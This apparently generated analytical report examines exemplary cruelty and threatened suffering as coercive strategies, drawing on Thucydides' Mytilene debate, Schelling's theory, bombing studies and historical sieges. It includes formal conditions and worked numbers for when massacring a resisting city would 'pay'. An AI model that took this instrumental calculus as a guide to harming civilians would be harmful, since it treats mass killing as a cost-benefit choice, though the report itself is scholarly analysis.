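# Exemplary cruelty and threatened suffering as rational coercive strategies

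## What a threat of suffering is

A threat of suffering is an attempt to change what someone does by making pain or loss the consequence of refusing. Armies have threatened besieged cities this way, governments their own subjects, and kidnappers the families of their captives. Often they never have to carry out the threat. At other times they do, sometimes in public, to change how other people behave. Much of the modern vocabulary for the subject comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy during the Cold War. The argument over whether such threats work is far older, and an unusually full record of it survives from Athens in 427 BC.

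### The debate over Mytilene

Mytilene was the leading city of Lesbos, an island off the coast of Asia Minor. It was an ally of Athens with privileges that included keeping its own fleet. In 428 BC, while Athens was at war with Sparta, Mytilene prepared to revolt. According to the Athenian historian Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, the Athenians sent forty ships and demanded that the Mytilenians hand over their fleet and pull down their walls or face war. They refused, and the Athenians blockaded the city by land and sea.

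The Spartans promised a relief fleet, which did not arrive in time. As food ran short, the city's leaders armed the common people for a last attack on the besiegers. Once armed, the people demanded a share of the remaining food and threatened to make their own peace if they were refused. The leaders then surrendered. Under the terms Thucydides reports, the Athenian general Paches promised not to imprison, enslave or kill any citizen until a Mytilenian embassy had pleaded the city's case in Athens.

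The Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill every adult man in Mytilene and enslave the women and children, and sent a galley to Paches with the order. By the next day many citizens thought it cruel to condemn a whole city for what the guilty had done. The authorities called a second assembly, and Thucydides gives two of the speeches.

Cleon, who had carried the original motion, wanted the order to stand. He said Athens's subjects obeyed it because it was strong, not because they were loyal. If a city that freely chose to revolt suffered no more than one the enemy had forced into it, he argued, every ally would revolt on the slightest pretext, since success would bring freedom and failure only a light punishment. Athens would lose lives and money in one siege after another, and win ruined towns that could pay no tribute. Killing the Mytilenians would teach the other allies that the penalty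 for rebellion was death. Cleon himself mentioned that Mytilene had revolted even after seeing Athens crush its rebellious neighbours, which counted against his argument. He blamed the privileges that had made the city arrogant.

Diodotus replied that the assembly should set aside the question of guilt and ask what served Athens. He doubted that the example would deter anyone, because no city revolts unless it expects to win, so the penalty for losing has little effect on its decision. Lawmakers had probably increased the penalties for serious crimes over the centuries, eventually to death, and people still committed those crimes.

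Diodotus then argued that, as things stood, a city that saw its revolt failing would come to terms while it could still repay the cost of the war and go on paying tribute. If the Athenians killed everyone whether a city surrendered early or late, the next rebels would prepare better and hold out to the end. He also claimed that the common people in the allied cities favoured Athens, and that those at Mytilene had forced the surrender as soon as they had arms. If the Athenians killed them along with the aristocrats who began the revolt, common people elsewhere would have no reason to stay out of the next one.

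Cleon and Diodotus both warned that Athens could be left with a captured town too ruined to pay. Cleon thought leniency would lead to this by encouraging revolts, while Diodotus thought a massacre would do so by lengthening sieges. They wanted the same thing for Athens but disagreed about how rebels decide what to do.

Neither Cleon nor Diodotus asked the assembly for pity. Cleon called it one of the failings most dangerous to an empire, and Diodotus said he did not want it to sway the vote either. But Harris (2013), in *How to Address the Athenian Assembly*, points out that Diodotus does make one argument from justice, that killing the people who handed over the city would wrong Athens's benefactors. Revulsion at the first decree had also led the Athenians to reopen the case, so the vote is poor evidence that calculation alone saved Mytilene.

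Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. A second galley set out about a day and a night behind the first, with its crew eating at the oars and sleeping in turns. It reached Mytilene just after Paches had read the order, as he was preparing to carry it out. On Cleon's motion, the Athenians still executed the men whom Paches had sent to Athens as ringleaders, rather more than a thousand of them. They also tore down the city's walls, took its ships and divided most of the island's land into 3,000 allotments, nearly all for Athenian shareholders. *The dikê of Diodotus*, a short paper on the language of the speech, finds something sinister in his closing advice to spare the city and judge the ringleaders at leisure, on the word of one general.

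### Taking and hurting

The Athenians tried two ways of removing Mytilene's fleet and walls. In 428 they ordered the Mytilenians to give up their ships and demolish their walls, and threatened war if they refused. In 427, once they controlled the city, they took the ships and demolished the walls themselves, without needing the Mytilenians' agreement.

Schelling (1966), in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, based his account of coercion on the difference between brute force and the power to hurt. Brute force is taking or holding something by strength, without needing the other side's consent, and it works on floods and weeds as well as on armies. The power to hurt is the ability to inflict pain or loss on someone, used to influence their choices. Schelling argued that causing pain gains nothing directly and is useful only if somebody changes their behaviour to avoid it, so it requires a victim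 who can suffer or has something to lose.

An army's strength matters only relative to the strength opposing it, so two armies can cancel each other out. The power to hurt does not cancel in this way, because two sides can hurt each other badly at the same time. Using brute force requires knowing what the enemy can do, while using the power to hurt requires knowing what the enemy treasures and fears. The power to hurt can also achieve more kinds of things than brute force. A strong man can drag a prisoner to jail, but with a painful arm hold he can get the prisoner to walk there.

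The same act can be brute force or a use of the power to hurt, depending on its purpose. In Schelling's example of the American wars against the Comanches, soldiers who killed them to be rid of them were using brute force, while soldiers who raided their villages to make them behave were using the power to hurt. The deaths may have looked much the same in both cases. The category can also depend on whose decision is being considered. To Londoners in 1940, German bombs were pain that might make them panic, but to Winston Churchill's government they were mainly a cause of inefficiency, since a few casualties were not going to change its policy.

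### The terms for threats and their victims

Schelling divided coercion into two kinds by the purpose of the threat. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from doing something. Compellence, a word he coined, is a threat meant to make someone do something or stop what they are already doing. The historian Tami Davis Biddle adds in *Coercion Theory* that the timing also differs, since a deterrer will punish the adversary if it acts, whereas a compeller usually punishes the adversary until it acts. The Athenian ultimatum of 428 was compellence. The massacre Cleon wanted was meant to deter people in other cities.

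That makes his proposal a case of exemplary punishment, which is harming one victim to influence others who learn of it. The men of Mytilene would have been dead, so the punishment could not have influenced them. Schelling quotes a clearer example from the Greek soldier Xenophon, who served under a Persian leader in Asia Minor. The leader burned down a group of villages to frighten the neighbouring tribes. He then sent prisoners into the hills to say that he would burn the other villages and destroy the crops unless the inhabitants came down and submitted.

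A reprisal is harm done in answer to an attack, often to people who did not commit it. Earlier in the same war the Athenians captured a party of enemy envoys on their way to Persia, killed them without trial and threw the bodies into a pit. Thucydides writes that they justified this by pointing out that the Spartans had caught Athenian and allied traders at sea, killed them and thrown them into pits. He adds that one of the envoys had already done Athens great damage and the Athenians were afraid of what he would do if he escaped, so the killing was also partly brute force.

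A hostage is a person held so that the threat of harming them will constrain others. Two years after the debate over Mytilene, the Athenians won a victory at Pylos. Thucydides records that they jailed their Spartan prisoners and resolved to kill them if the Peloponnesians invaded Athenian territory again. Schelling thought hostages were the purest form of the power to hurt, because holding them serves almost no purpose except to threaten harm. Biddle notes that once the captor kills the hostage, the other side no longer has a reason to concede.

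Credibility is the target's belief that the threat will be carried out if it refuses, and assurance is its belief that it will be spared if it complies. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* expresses assurance as a promise: "if you comply, I will not harm you." People who make threats tend to think hard about credibility but take assurance for granted. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), a study of threats against states with nuclear weapons programmes, the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that this is a serious error because "pain sheds its coercive power when it cannot be avoided."

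Diodotus had made much the same point. Cleon wanted the allies to be certain that Athens would punish revolt, but Diodotus saw that a rebel city also has to believe it can save itself by giving in. When Mytilene surrendered, Paches could promise the citizens safety only until the Athenian assembly had decided their fate, and the assembly first decided to kill the men. Whether a target gives way depends on both beliefs, as well as on how much pain it expects and what it would lose by complying.

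### What "rational" means

In this report, an agent is rational if it chooses effective means to its ends, given its beliefs. This is the usual sense of the word in the theory of bargaining and conflict, and calling a massacre rational in this sense does not defend it. Philosophers call this instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) treats it as an important and presumably indispensable part of practical reason, and reports that some philosophers take it to be the whole.

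An agent can be rational in this sense without being benevolent. A torturer who picks the method most likely to get what he wants is rational, and so is a doctor who picks the best treatment. Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental* that if practical rationality is nothing more than this, it is not always rational to be moral. Some philosophers disagree, holding that a proper account of reason rules out wicked ends. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because the narrow sense is enough for asking what a capable agent would do with whatever ends it has.

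A rational agent does not need true beliefs either. Cleon and Diodotus could both have been rational, since each recommended a policy that made sense if he was right about the allies. Cleon urged the Athenians to act while their anger was fresh, but Harris warns against underestimating how rational many of his arguments are. Better reasoning here includes forming more accurate beliefs as well as choosing better means, so if both men had reasoned better, their views should have moved closer together. Whether they would have ended up closer to favoring mercy or massacre depends on how rebels actually respond to exemplary punishment, which good reasoning alone cannot determine in advance.

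### Cruelty as a means and as an end

Cleon's speech also mixes two motives. When he says that the punishment will teach the other allies a lesson, he is recommending instrumental cruelty, which is suffering inflicted as a means to something else. When he tells the Athenians to remember how they felt at the moment of danger and to pay the Mytilenians back, he comes close to intrinsic cruelty, which is suffering inflicted because the agent wants the victim to suffer. A rough test is whether the agent would choose a painless way to get the same result, which a purely instrumental agent would do, at least if it had no greater drawbacks, and an agent that wants the suffering for itself would not.

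Schelling's theory applies only to instrumental cruelty. He wrote that hurting people has no purpose except to influence someone, unless it is done for sport or revenge. Coercion is possible when an enemy's pain gives us little satisfaction compared with what the enemy could do for us. If that pain were our greatest delight, we would gain nothing by holding back, so there would be nothing to bargain about. Schelling did not think all violence in war fits this pattern, and he cited the slaughter in Jerusalem in 1099, when Crusaders who had suffered while besieging the city broke in and killed without restraint. Atrocities usually have mixed motives, and it takes separate evidence to tell them apart.

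An instrumentally cruel agent would also rather not carry out its threats. Schelling observed that a threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out, and that a successful threat can look merciful from outside. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet the Danes submitted because they feared German violence. A kidnapper who returns a child safely after the family pays has still used the power to hurt. A skilful coercer might therefore inflict less pain than a clumsy one while controlling more people.

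### Less suffering or more

This raises the question of whether better reasoning leads agents to inflict less suffering or more. People often expect less, because they see cruelty as a mistake that comes from anger or poor judgement and that reasoning can correct. The opposite view is that agents use cruelty as a tool, and better reasoning helps them use it more effectively.

The Spartan admiral Alcidas, whose fleet arrived too late to help Mytilene, killed most of the prisoners he had taken along the coast. According to Thucydides, envoys from a group of Samians then told him that he was killing men who had never raised a hand against him, and that he would turn far more friends into enemies than enemies into friends. Alcidas agreed and released some of the captives he still held. In the account that Schelling repeats, Genghis Khan at first exterminated the peoples he defeated because he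 believed they could never be friends. He later realized that they were more useful to him alive, and he drove captive women, children and old men in front of his army so that anyone who resisted would have to kill them first. This was more calculated than extermination, though it may well have left more people alive.

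## When the threat of pain brings compliance

Alcidas killed prisoners who had never fought him, so people along that coast had little reason to think that staying out of the war would keep them safe. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that pain changes what people do only when they expect more of it and can avoid it by complying. Compliance cannot undo past harm, so that harm matters only as a sign of what may follow. The victim must also know what the coercer wants. Schelling cited a 1937 lecture by Lord Portal, a British air commander, on using bombers to police the empire. Portal said that a law-breaking tribe must have some way to avoid the bombs, and that the British must explain it to the tribe as clearly as possible.

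### The compliance condition

Suppose an army demands a town's grain and threatens to burn the town if it refuses. Let C be what the town loses by handing over the grain, and H what it loses if the army burns it. Let p be the chance of burning if the town refuses and q the chance if it complies, both as the townspeople judge them. On average, refusing costs pH and complying costs C + qH. The town does better by complying when C + qH is less than pH, which rearranges to:

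C < (p − q)H

Credibility means a high p, and assurance means a low q. The table shows how they work together when the grain is worth 20.

| Situation | H | p | q | (p − q)H | The town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town believes both the threat and the promise | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | complies |
| The town doubts the promise | 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | refuses |
| Same doubt, three times the harm | 300 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | complies |
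| Twice the harm, but the town doubts the threat | 200 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 10 | refuses |
| Burning is equally likely either way | 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | refuses |
| Equally likely either way, ten times the harm | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | refuses |

A crueller threat can make up for a weak promise as long as p is higher than q. When p equals q, the right-hand side is zero however large H is, so extra cruelty has no effect. If q is higher than p, perhaps because a town that has opened its gates is easier to burn, a crueller threat gives the town more reason to fight.

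Cruelty can also change p and q. A reputation for massacre may convince the town that the army will burn it even if it surrenders, which raises q. A threat may also be so extreme that the town doubts anyone would carry it out, which lowers p.

The condition is a simplification. It treats the target as one person who both decides and suffers the consequences, whereas in a war the government usually decides and other people suffer. It also assumes that the target would give up what the coercer wants in exchange for enough safety, but some people will not give up certain things for any amount of safety.

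### Why compellence is usually harder than deterrence

A deterrer can draw a line, prepare a response and wait for the other side to decide whether to cross it, but a compeller has to act first, or promise to, and can always put it off. Sechser (2011) reports in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* that Schelling thought having to move first made compellent threats less believable, which lowers p.

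Compellence also depends more on assurance than deterrence does. According to *Deterrence and Compellence*, a university lecture outline, a deterrer makes the status quo good and issues a threat, while a compeller makes the status quo bad and issues a promise. A compeller that is already hurting the target has to persuade it that the pain will stop if it complies.

Deadlines are another difficulty for compellence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a target can stall if a demand has no time limit. Schelling thought compellence needed a deadline, but Sechser found that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit one, because leaders like to keep their options open.

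Giving in to a compellent threat is also more visible than giving in to a deterrent one, because the state has to hand something over or reverse a policy, often in public. A state that is deterred does nothing, and can say it never meant to attack. Sechser cites the political scientist Robert Art, who argues that the pain and humiliation of compellence stir up the target's passions. People also tend to resist losing what they already have, and both effects raise C.

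The political scientist Barry Posen, whom Sechser cites, argues that yielding to a compellent threat invites more demands. A target that expects this will count later concessions as part of C, so it may refuse a small demand even when the threatened harm is large.

People disagree about whether a threat is meant to deter or to compel. In the 1950s, American officials thought they were deterring China from attacking Taiwan. Chinese leaders could see the same threats as an attempt to force them to accept the division of their country.

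### How often threats between states succeed

Sechser collected 210 episodes between November 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation and backed the demand with a threat of military force. He left out threats between states already at war and threats against rebels and terrorists. The target complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4%.

Biddle reports a lower figure from the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35% of the time. Sechser cites two studies of deterrent threats made to protect a third country, which found success rates of about 59% and 50%. Deterrence therefore seems to work more often, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because the two kinds of threat arise in different circumstances.

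Challengers that mobilized troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those that did not. This fits the idea that the target has to believe the threat. Military strength did not seem to help. Challengers that spent more than their targets on armed forces succeeded in 36.2% of episodes, compared with 59.6% for the rest. Sechser has argued elsewhere that a target facing a powerful challenger has more of its reputation at stake, and so more reason to stand firm.

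These comparisons do not control for other differences between the episodes. The threats include plans to seize territory by force as well as plans to hurt people, so the figures are only a rough measure of how well threats of suffering work.

A larger problem is that researchers who count explicit threats may miss the most effective ones, because these may never be stated. In 1847 an American army held Mexico City, and the United States traded the city back for everything it wanted from the war. Schelling remarks that the Americans did not have to say what they could do to the city.

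In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes between a strong state and a weak one, the weak state gives way in 60 before the strong one demands anything. The strong state makes explicit threats in the other 40, and 16 succeed. The recorded success rate is 40%, but fear of harm got the strong state what it wanted in 76 of the 100 disputes.

Selection can also distort the rate in the other direction. Leaders may avoid making threats they expect to fail, which makes threats look more effective than they would be if leaders tried them everywhere. Other leaders want the target to refuse. Austria's leaders hoped Serbia would reject their ultimatum in July 1914 and give them a justification for war. Sechser kept potentially insincere threats in his data because their insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight. Successes are even harder to count in deterrence, since a state that did not attack may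 never have planned to.

### Punishment and denial

Schelling's theory suggests that a government will give way if the other side can hurt its people badly enough. Pape (1996) argued in *Bombing to Win* that punishment, which means hurting civilians or threatening to, rarely makes governments yield. He thought they yield instead to denial, which means convincing them that their military plans will fail.

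The compliance condition covers both denial and punishment. Suppose a province is worth 200 to a government that thinks it has a 50% chance of holding it by fighting. The government then loses an expected 100 by giving up the province, so threatened harm worth 50 is not enough. If the coercer damages the government's army until the chance of holding the province drops to 20%, the government loses only 40 by giving it up, and the same threat works. Damaging the army is a form of denial, which lowers C, whereas punishment tries to raise the right-hand side of the condition.

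Pape studied strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991 (over thirty according to his book's summary, 40 according to his *Hammer and Anvil* (2022)). He concluded that punishment is rarely, if ever, effective, and that there are few cases where anyone seriously debates whether it was decisive.

Pape's best comparison comes from Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968, American bombing failed to make North Vietnam end the insurgency in the South. In 1972 a similar campaign helped get the North to negotiate, although it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. He attributes the difference to the North's switch from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop together. The comparison is imperfect because by 1972 the United States was also withdrawing troops and was ready to settle for less.

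Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested the argument statistically on every attempt to coerce by air power from 1917 to 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their count of 53 attempts, of which 19 (36%) succeeded. Success was more likely when the target's military was more vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, as one would expect if the leaders who decide face a very high C.

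A sample of only 53 cases may be too small to reveal a modest effect of civilian vulnerability. Governments also tend to bomb after other threats have failed, so the targets in both studies had already proved hard to coerce. The studies are therefore better evidence about bombing civilians during a serious war than about the fear of bombing before one.

Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, criticize Pape's categories because military leaders, for example, are arguably part of the armed forces. They also object that he counts bombing as a success only if the enemy surrenders long before complete defeat. By that standard the bombing of Germany failed, even though it made the ground war much easier. The objection is fair as a point about the value of air power, but Pape's standard makes sense for judging coercion, because an army that has to fight all the way to Berlin is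 winning by brute force. Venable and Lukasik agree with Pape that punishment is unlikely to work.

One disputed case is Serbia's decision to give up control of Kosovo in 1999, after weeks of NATO bombing. Venable and Lukasik point out that Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic became willing to negotiate only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia, and that Serbs believed it was attacking civilians on purpose. Pape accepts that this may be the one case in a century where punishment worked, but he thinks Milosevic was more afraid of a ground invasion. NATO had deployed over 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders.

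The other is Japan in 1945. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, an article that shares its title with Pape's book, argues that punishment rather than denial ended the war there. The firebombing of Tokyo alone caused an estimated 100,000 civilian casualties. Schelling believed that military victory decided the world wars, but he too treated the atomic bombs as the great exception, because their purpose was to inflict pain and threaten more. But American aircraft had also mined Japan's ports, and the Soviet Union entered the war in the same week as the atomic bombings, so it is hard to separate the effect of pain from that of approaching defeat.

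Denial, the alternative, is slow and expensive. Pape warns that successful coercion usually saves a government little time or money compared with winning the war outright. Meduza's *Five years of war have narrowed to two cities* (2026) notes that the United States and Israel bombed Iran for six months without a decisive result.

### What bombing does to civilians

Some strategists before the Second World War expected bombing to work through public opinion. The Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted that heavy enough bombing would lead people to overthrow their rulers. Allied air attacks then killed about 360,000 Germans, but there was no mass uprising.

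In *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020) looked for smaller effects. They collected the cases of almost 2,000 people tried for political crimes before the Nazi People's Court in 1943 and 1944, on charges ranging from defeatist remarks to plots to kill Hitler. They compared the timing of resistance with the timing of bombing across 936 German towns and cities. Because the Allies might have bombed places where resistance was changing for other reasons, the researchers used wind speeds to predict when bombs would fall, since wind affects bombing but there is no obvious reason for it to affect resistance.

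Doubling the volume of bombs raised the number of resistance cases by 4.8%. The researchers also studied 352 of Germany's most successful fighter pilots, who shot down an average of 1.9 Allied aircraft a month. After the Allies bombed a pilot's home town, his rate fell by 10–30%.

Allied bombing weakened support for the Nazi regime but produced nothing close to a surrender. The people under the bombs could not make peace for Germany, and they risked execution if they resisted the regime. Hitler could have made peace, but most of the pain fell on other people, and he would have lost everything in defeat. Adena and colleagues suggest that the lack of an open revolt may reflect the regime's power to repress more than German morale.

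Bombing may have a clearer effect on what people want after a war. *Martyrs, Morale, and Militarism* (Inoue, Weinstein and Yamagishi, 2025) compares Japanese cities that suffered different amounts of destruction and numbers of military deaths. Urban destruction led to more pacifist voting after the war, while military deaths led to more support for the party that wants Japan to rearm. Both effects have outlasted most of the people who experienced the war, but these changes in attitudes came too late to help anyone coerce Japan during it.

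Researchers have been able to ask people about concessions while Russia is still bombing Ukraine. The Atlantic Council cites United Nations figures showing that the war killed more than 2,500 Ukrainian civilians in 2025, 31% more than the year before. It also reports a European assessment that Russian attacks on civilians increased whenever the Trump administration tried to advance peace talks. This pattern would fit an attempt to gain leverage, though it doesn't prove one.

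For *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) surveyed 2,580 Ukrainians in the winter of 2024–25. They asked each person to choose between paired war strategies that differed in expected deaths, the risk of a nuclear strike, and how much territory and independence Ukraine would keep. When a Russian-controlled government was not one of the options, 65% chose to keep all of Ukraine's territory whatever the other consequences, down from 72% in July 2022. Raising the highest projected number of military deaths from 24,000 to 160,000 made little difference. Attitudes had not shifted more in places that had suffered more shelling, although opposite shifts among people there could have cancelled each other out.

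Other surveys suggest that the effect of violence depends on how long it lasts. *Red lines versus negotiables* (Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues, 2025) found that in July 2022, Ukrainians who had come under gunfire or sheltered from bombs were somewhat more open to certain concessions, as Schelling's argument predicts. By May 2023, support for a settlement had fallen, especially among people who had lost friends or relatives. *Bombing to Lose*, a 2026 conference paper by Kyzym, used fourteen rounds of surveys to compare people interviewed before an airstrike with people interviewed after it, and found tentative evidence that strikes reduced support for giving up territory.

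Bombing has not made Russians more willing to give in either. CSIS's *Russian Attitudes Are Shifting as the War’s Effects Come Home* reports that Ukrainian drone strikes in April and May 2026 appear to have raised Russian support for the war at first. Russians had become more favourable to peace talks after their own government called up men to fight in the partial mobilization of September 2022.

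Distrust of Russian promises may partly explain the Ukrainian response. Re:Russia's *Between the Inevitable and the Unreliable* (2026) describes a society that is willing to discuss territorial concessions but sees them as futile, and cites surveys from January 2026 in which bombardment and power cuts had not weakened the will to resist. People who expect Russia to attack again after a concession see little difference between the chance of being attacked if they refuse and the chance if they concede. More bombing could then make their lives much worse without giving them a reason to concede.

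## Massacring cities that resist

The compliance condition describes one target deciding whether to give in. An army at the start of a long campaign faces many targets and can use its treatment of one city to influence the rest, as Cleon wanted Athens to do with Mytilene. A massacre may persuade other cities to open their gates, sparing the army a siege at each.

### When a massacre pays for itself

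Suppose an army has captured a city that resisted and has n more to take. It loses S in lives, money and time when it storms a city, and nothing when a city surrenders. If the army spares the captured city, each later one surrenders with probability s0, so the army's expected loss is (1 − s0)S per city.

If the army massacres the inhabitants instead, the probability of surrender becomes s1. Cities that still resist now fight harder, because their people expect to die if they lose, so storming one costs S + x. The army then expects to pay (1 − s1)(S + x) for each city, which saves it (s1 − s0)S − (1 − s1)x. Let M be the cost of the massacre, including the taxes and labour the dead would have provided. The massacre pays when:

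n[(s1 − s0)S − (1 − s1)x] > M

If s0 = 0.3, s1 = 0.7, S = 5, x = 2 and M = 12, then for each city ahead the army gains 0.4 × 5 = 2 from the greater chance of surrender and loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to harder fighting, a net gain of 1.4. With ten cities ahead it gains 14, more than the 12 it lost by carrying out the massacre. With eight it gains only 11.2, so it would have done better to spare the city.

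The result depends heavily on s1. If the massacre raises the chance of surrender only to 0.5, the army gains 1 and loses 1 for each city, so the massacre never produces a net gain, however many cities remain. If the army kills people who surrender as well, s1 falls, because the next city has less to gain by surrendering. The result also depends on cities expecting the army to do the same again, a belief that formal models of reputation are designed to explain.

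When Louis XII of France was planning to invade Milan, he reportedly meant to treat the first place he took by force with great cruelty, so that the rest would surrender. The marquis of Mantua brought this news back from France in 1499, according to *Why mass murder happened* (Bowd, 2018), a study of the wars that France, Spain and others fought in Italy from 1494.

### Assyrian impalement

The kings of Assyria, who conquered much of the Middle East between the ninth and seventh centuries BC, boasted of their cruelty in inscriptions and palace carvings. One of their punishments was impalement on a tall stake. Radner (2015), in *High visibility punishment and deterrent*, reviewed the surviving texts and images and found fewer cases than Assyria's reputation suggests. She concludes that the Assyrians impaled a few selected people at a time, where as many others as possible would see them.

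The only apparent record of a mass impalement may be a copying mistake. In one inscription King Assurnasirpal II claims to have impaled 700 soldiers outside the city of Pitura in 879 BC, but in another he claims only five. Radner thinks five is correct, because the next line of the first inscription mentions 700 enemy soldiers killed in a different battle, and the engraver could have copied the number from there. She also points out that impaling hundreds of men would have taken a lot of timber and work. If five bodies frighten the next city about as much as 700, killing the other 695 men adds to M with little extra effect.

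Assurnasirpal destroyed Pitura, piled up the heads of its soldiers and burned its boys and girls. He did this to warn the surrounding land of Dirru, and he says that his army then subdued its "fifty cities".

Assurnasirpal impaled live prisoners around the walls of Amedi and Uda during his sieges of the cities in 866 BC, and at Amedi his men also cut down the orchards. Radner argues that doing this gradually and in public gave the inhabitants time to call for a stop. Both cities submitted. In an earlier revolt, at Suru, he had flayed the usurper's supporters but spared the nobles and elders who came over to him, which gave people a reason to change sides early.

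These successes come from the king's own account, and fear was not their only cause. The 700 enemy soldiers died in the battle that followed Pitura, so at least some of Dirru's people fought on after the example. In 731 BC another king, Tiglath-pileser III, impaled the captured leader of Sarrabanu in front of the city gate. The inhabitants still held out, and the Assyrians had to build a siege ramp and bring up battering rams. The effect of such examples did not last either, since Assyrian armies were still hanging corpses around defeated cities in the 650s BC, more than two centuries after Assurnasirpal.

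### The Mongol offer of terms

In the thirteenth century the Mongols made the choice explicit. The legal scholar Samuel White writes that their law code, the Yassa, required them to declare war properly and promise to spare a population that submitted voluntarily. He calls their strong duty to keep their word the "great principle" of their laws of war. In 1251 the ruler Möngke told his brother Hülegü to treat everyone who submitted with kindness and to humiliate anyone who resisted. Only fragments of the Yassa survive, so it is hard to tell how closely commanders followed it.

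The Mongols called a city that refused to surrender a "bad city". In *A Programme of Terror and Cruelty*, Giessauf describes how they drove the people of such cities outside the walls and killed them as a warning to others. The massacres and the offer of surrender terms together probably made the threat and the promise believable.

The Mongols did not always spare people who surrendered. John of Plano Carpini, a friar whom the pope sent to them in 1245, mentioned their treachery towards such people in the heading of his chapter on how they fought. The best-known case is Merv, in Central Asia, in 1221. According to the Persian historian Juvaini, its governor surrendered after Genghis Khan's son Tolui made him reassuring promises. Tolui's troops then led the people out of the city and killed nearly all of them, sparing some craftsmen and children.

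News of a broken promise ought to make the next city more cautious, and it apparently did in a small Italian case that Bowd describes. In July 1496 the Florentines accepted the surrender of a garrison at Ponte di Sacco, promising the soldiers their lives and property, and then shot 54 French soldiers. Two weeks later a mostly French garrison at nearby Palaia insisted on sureties before agreeing to the same terms. The account comes from a chronicler from Pisa, which was at war with Florence, so he may have made the Florentines look worse than they were.

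Nobody knows how many people the Mongols killed. Juvaini counts more than 1.3 million dead at Merv alone, and the Arab historian Ibn al-Athir counts 700,000. Both figures are probably higher than the number of people the city could have held, even with refugees. Ibn al-Athir also tells of a Mongol who had no weapon and ordered a prisoner to lie down and wait while he fetched a sword. The prisoner obeyed. Giessauf considers such details exaggerated but takes the story as evidence of how frightened people were.

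Most of the chroniclers came from peoples the Mongols had attacked. Hatanaka notes in *More Than Strategy*, a student paper on these sources, that Juvaini had a different bias because he governed Baghdad for the Mongols. Exaggeration would also have suited the Mongols, and White thinks they spread some of it themselves. The next city would decide based on what its people had heard, so an inflated death toll could raise s1 without more killing.

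A massacre also killed people the attacker could have used. At Bukhara, Genghis Khan spared the inhabitants and then forced the fit men to join his attack on Samarkand. Captives like these shielded his army, filled in moats and built siege engines under fire, taking losses that Mongol soldiers would otherwise have suffered.

### The European right of sack

Under European custom, a besieger first invited the garrison to surrender, then used artillery to open a "practicable breach", a gap in the walls wide enough for an assault. A garrison that surrendered then could usually expect terms. If the attackers had to storm the breach, they could lawfully kill the garrison and sack the town. As the sixteenth-century jurist Alberico Gentili wrote, "Cities are sacked when taken; they are not sacked when surrendered." *Surrender in Medieval Europe* (Gillingham, 2012) describes this treatment as an ancient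 practice that lasted through the Middle Ages.

The historian Gavin Daly (2022), in *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century*, gives three traditional justifications for the sack. It avenged the men the attackers had lost in an unnecessary assault, it frightened other towns into surrendering sooner, and it rewarded the soldiers for the danger and hardship. Only frightening other towns depends on there being more of them to take, since soldiers can want revenge or plunder as much at the last siege of a war as at the first.

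A known rule made it easier for a city to believe that surrendering would save it. But the governor decided whether to surrender, and his own ruler might execute him for giving up too early. A French military contract of 1431 stipulated a month's defence. Civilians would suffer most in a sack but often had little say in the decision.

In May 1631, during the Thirty Years' War, the Holy Roman Emperor's troops stormed the Protestant city of Magdeburg. The massacre and fire killed an estimated 20,000 people and left the city too ruined to shelter the army or pay taxes. Protestants across Germany were outraged, and that September Saxony allied with Sweden against the emperor, though his army's invasion of Saxony was a more immediate reason.

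A later war in Spain is a better test because the same commander conducted two sieges. In 1707 the Duke of Berwick, fighting for King Philip V, took Xativa after a stubborn defence. His troops sacked the town, and he then had it razed, in his words "to impress terror" and prevent similar obstinacy. Seven years later the people of Barcelona, including women and clergy, resisted him anyway. They asked for terms only after his troops had fought their way inside. Berwick said he now had the right to kill everyone, but he promised the inhabitants their lives and forbade plunder. This was the last major siege of the war, so he had few other cities to frighten, though Daly does not claim that this was why he spared Barcelona.

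### Terror or military superiority

An army that massacres a city has also shown that it can capture one. Either fact might persuade the next city to surrender.

The risk of massacre for a city that resists is the chance that the attackers take it multiplied by the chance that they then massacre its people. If both chances are 90%, the risk is 81%. If the attackers have only a 10% chance of taking the city, the risk is 9%, and even certain massacre after capture would raise it only to 10%. In 1242 a Mongol force that had just ravaged Croatia attacked the coastal town of Trogir, failed to take it and withdrew.

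The massacre can easily get too much credit for later surrenders. Suppose that capturing the first city would by itself have raised the chance of each later surrender from 0.3 to 0.6, and that the massacre raised it only from 0.6 to 0.7. With the same costs as before, the massacre gains 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per city and loses 0.6 to harder fighting, so it would be a mistake however many cities remained. The commander would still see surrenders rise from 30% to 70% and might well conclude that terror worked.

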